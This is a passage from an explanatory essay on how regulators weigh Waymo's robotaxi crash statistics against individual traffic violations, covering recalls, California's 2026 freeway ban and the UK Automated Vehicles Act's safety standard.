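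These positions conflict less than they seem to, because most remedies are narrower than a ban. Waymo kept its cars on the road while it corrected how they responded to gates and school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that, when the company announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer cited a pedestrian injury crash rate 12 times lower than that of human drivers and said in the same statement that Waymo's behaviour should be better.

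Both kinds of judgment also appear in the recall process. During its investigation of the collisions with gates, NHTSA discussed with Waymo how to evaluate "comparative risk". Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on the school-bus recall.

The comparison with human drivers can help determine how urgent a correction is and whether the cars may keep driving in the meantime. It didn't settle whether Waymo had a defect to report in either case.

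### When the remedy is a ban: freeways in California

The two positions conflict more sharply when the regulator withdraws a whole service. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and on 6 November another had tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, while Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

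The California DMV based its freeway ban on Waymo's cars repeatedly entering places where people were working, and didn't wait for a collision. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that these entries continued after Waymo's corrections earlier in the year. The department will consider lifting the ban only after Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, so a lower average crash rate would not be enough.

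A supporter of the total-harm view might object, perhaps rightly, that the ban sends some passengers back to driving themselves. Waymo's published comparison can't support this objection, because it excludes freeways from both Waymo's miles and the human benchmark. The comparison does apply to city streets, where the department left the service running. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year because it had more cars on the road.

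Waymo suspended freeway service in other states too, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy for it. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

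Tesla has faced federal scrutiny even sooner after a launch. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into its Cybercab one day after the service started in Austin, when the service could hardly have built up an average record to judge.

### Which human driver sets the standard?

A comparison with human drivers also depends on which drivers it includes. Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers on the road, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for estimating how the fleet changes the number of injuries, if its cars replace average drivers.

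The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for safer roads overall and for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel both safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Total harm and individual violations are therefore separate tests, and a low crash rate doesn't satisfy the second. The Act doesn't require zero violations, so someone still has to decide how many are acceptable.

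Waymo's crash record can't show whether its cars would meet the British standard for safety, because calculating a crash rate for careful drivers requires knowing how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, and nobody records that. Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver when it assesses collision avoidance, but not in crashes per mile. The company keeps its crash record separate from the decision about whether a car is safe enough to release, which it bases on a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular version of the system poses no unreasonable risk.
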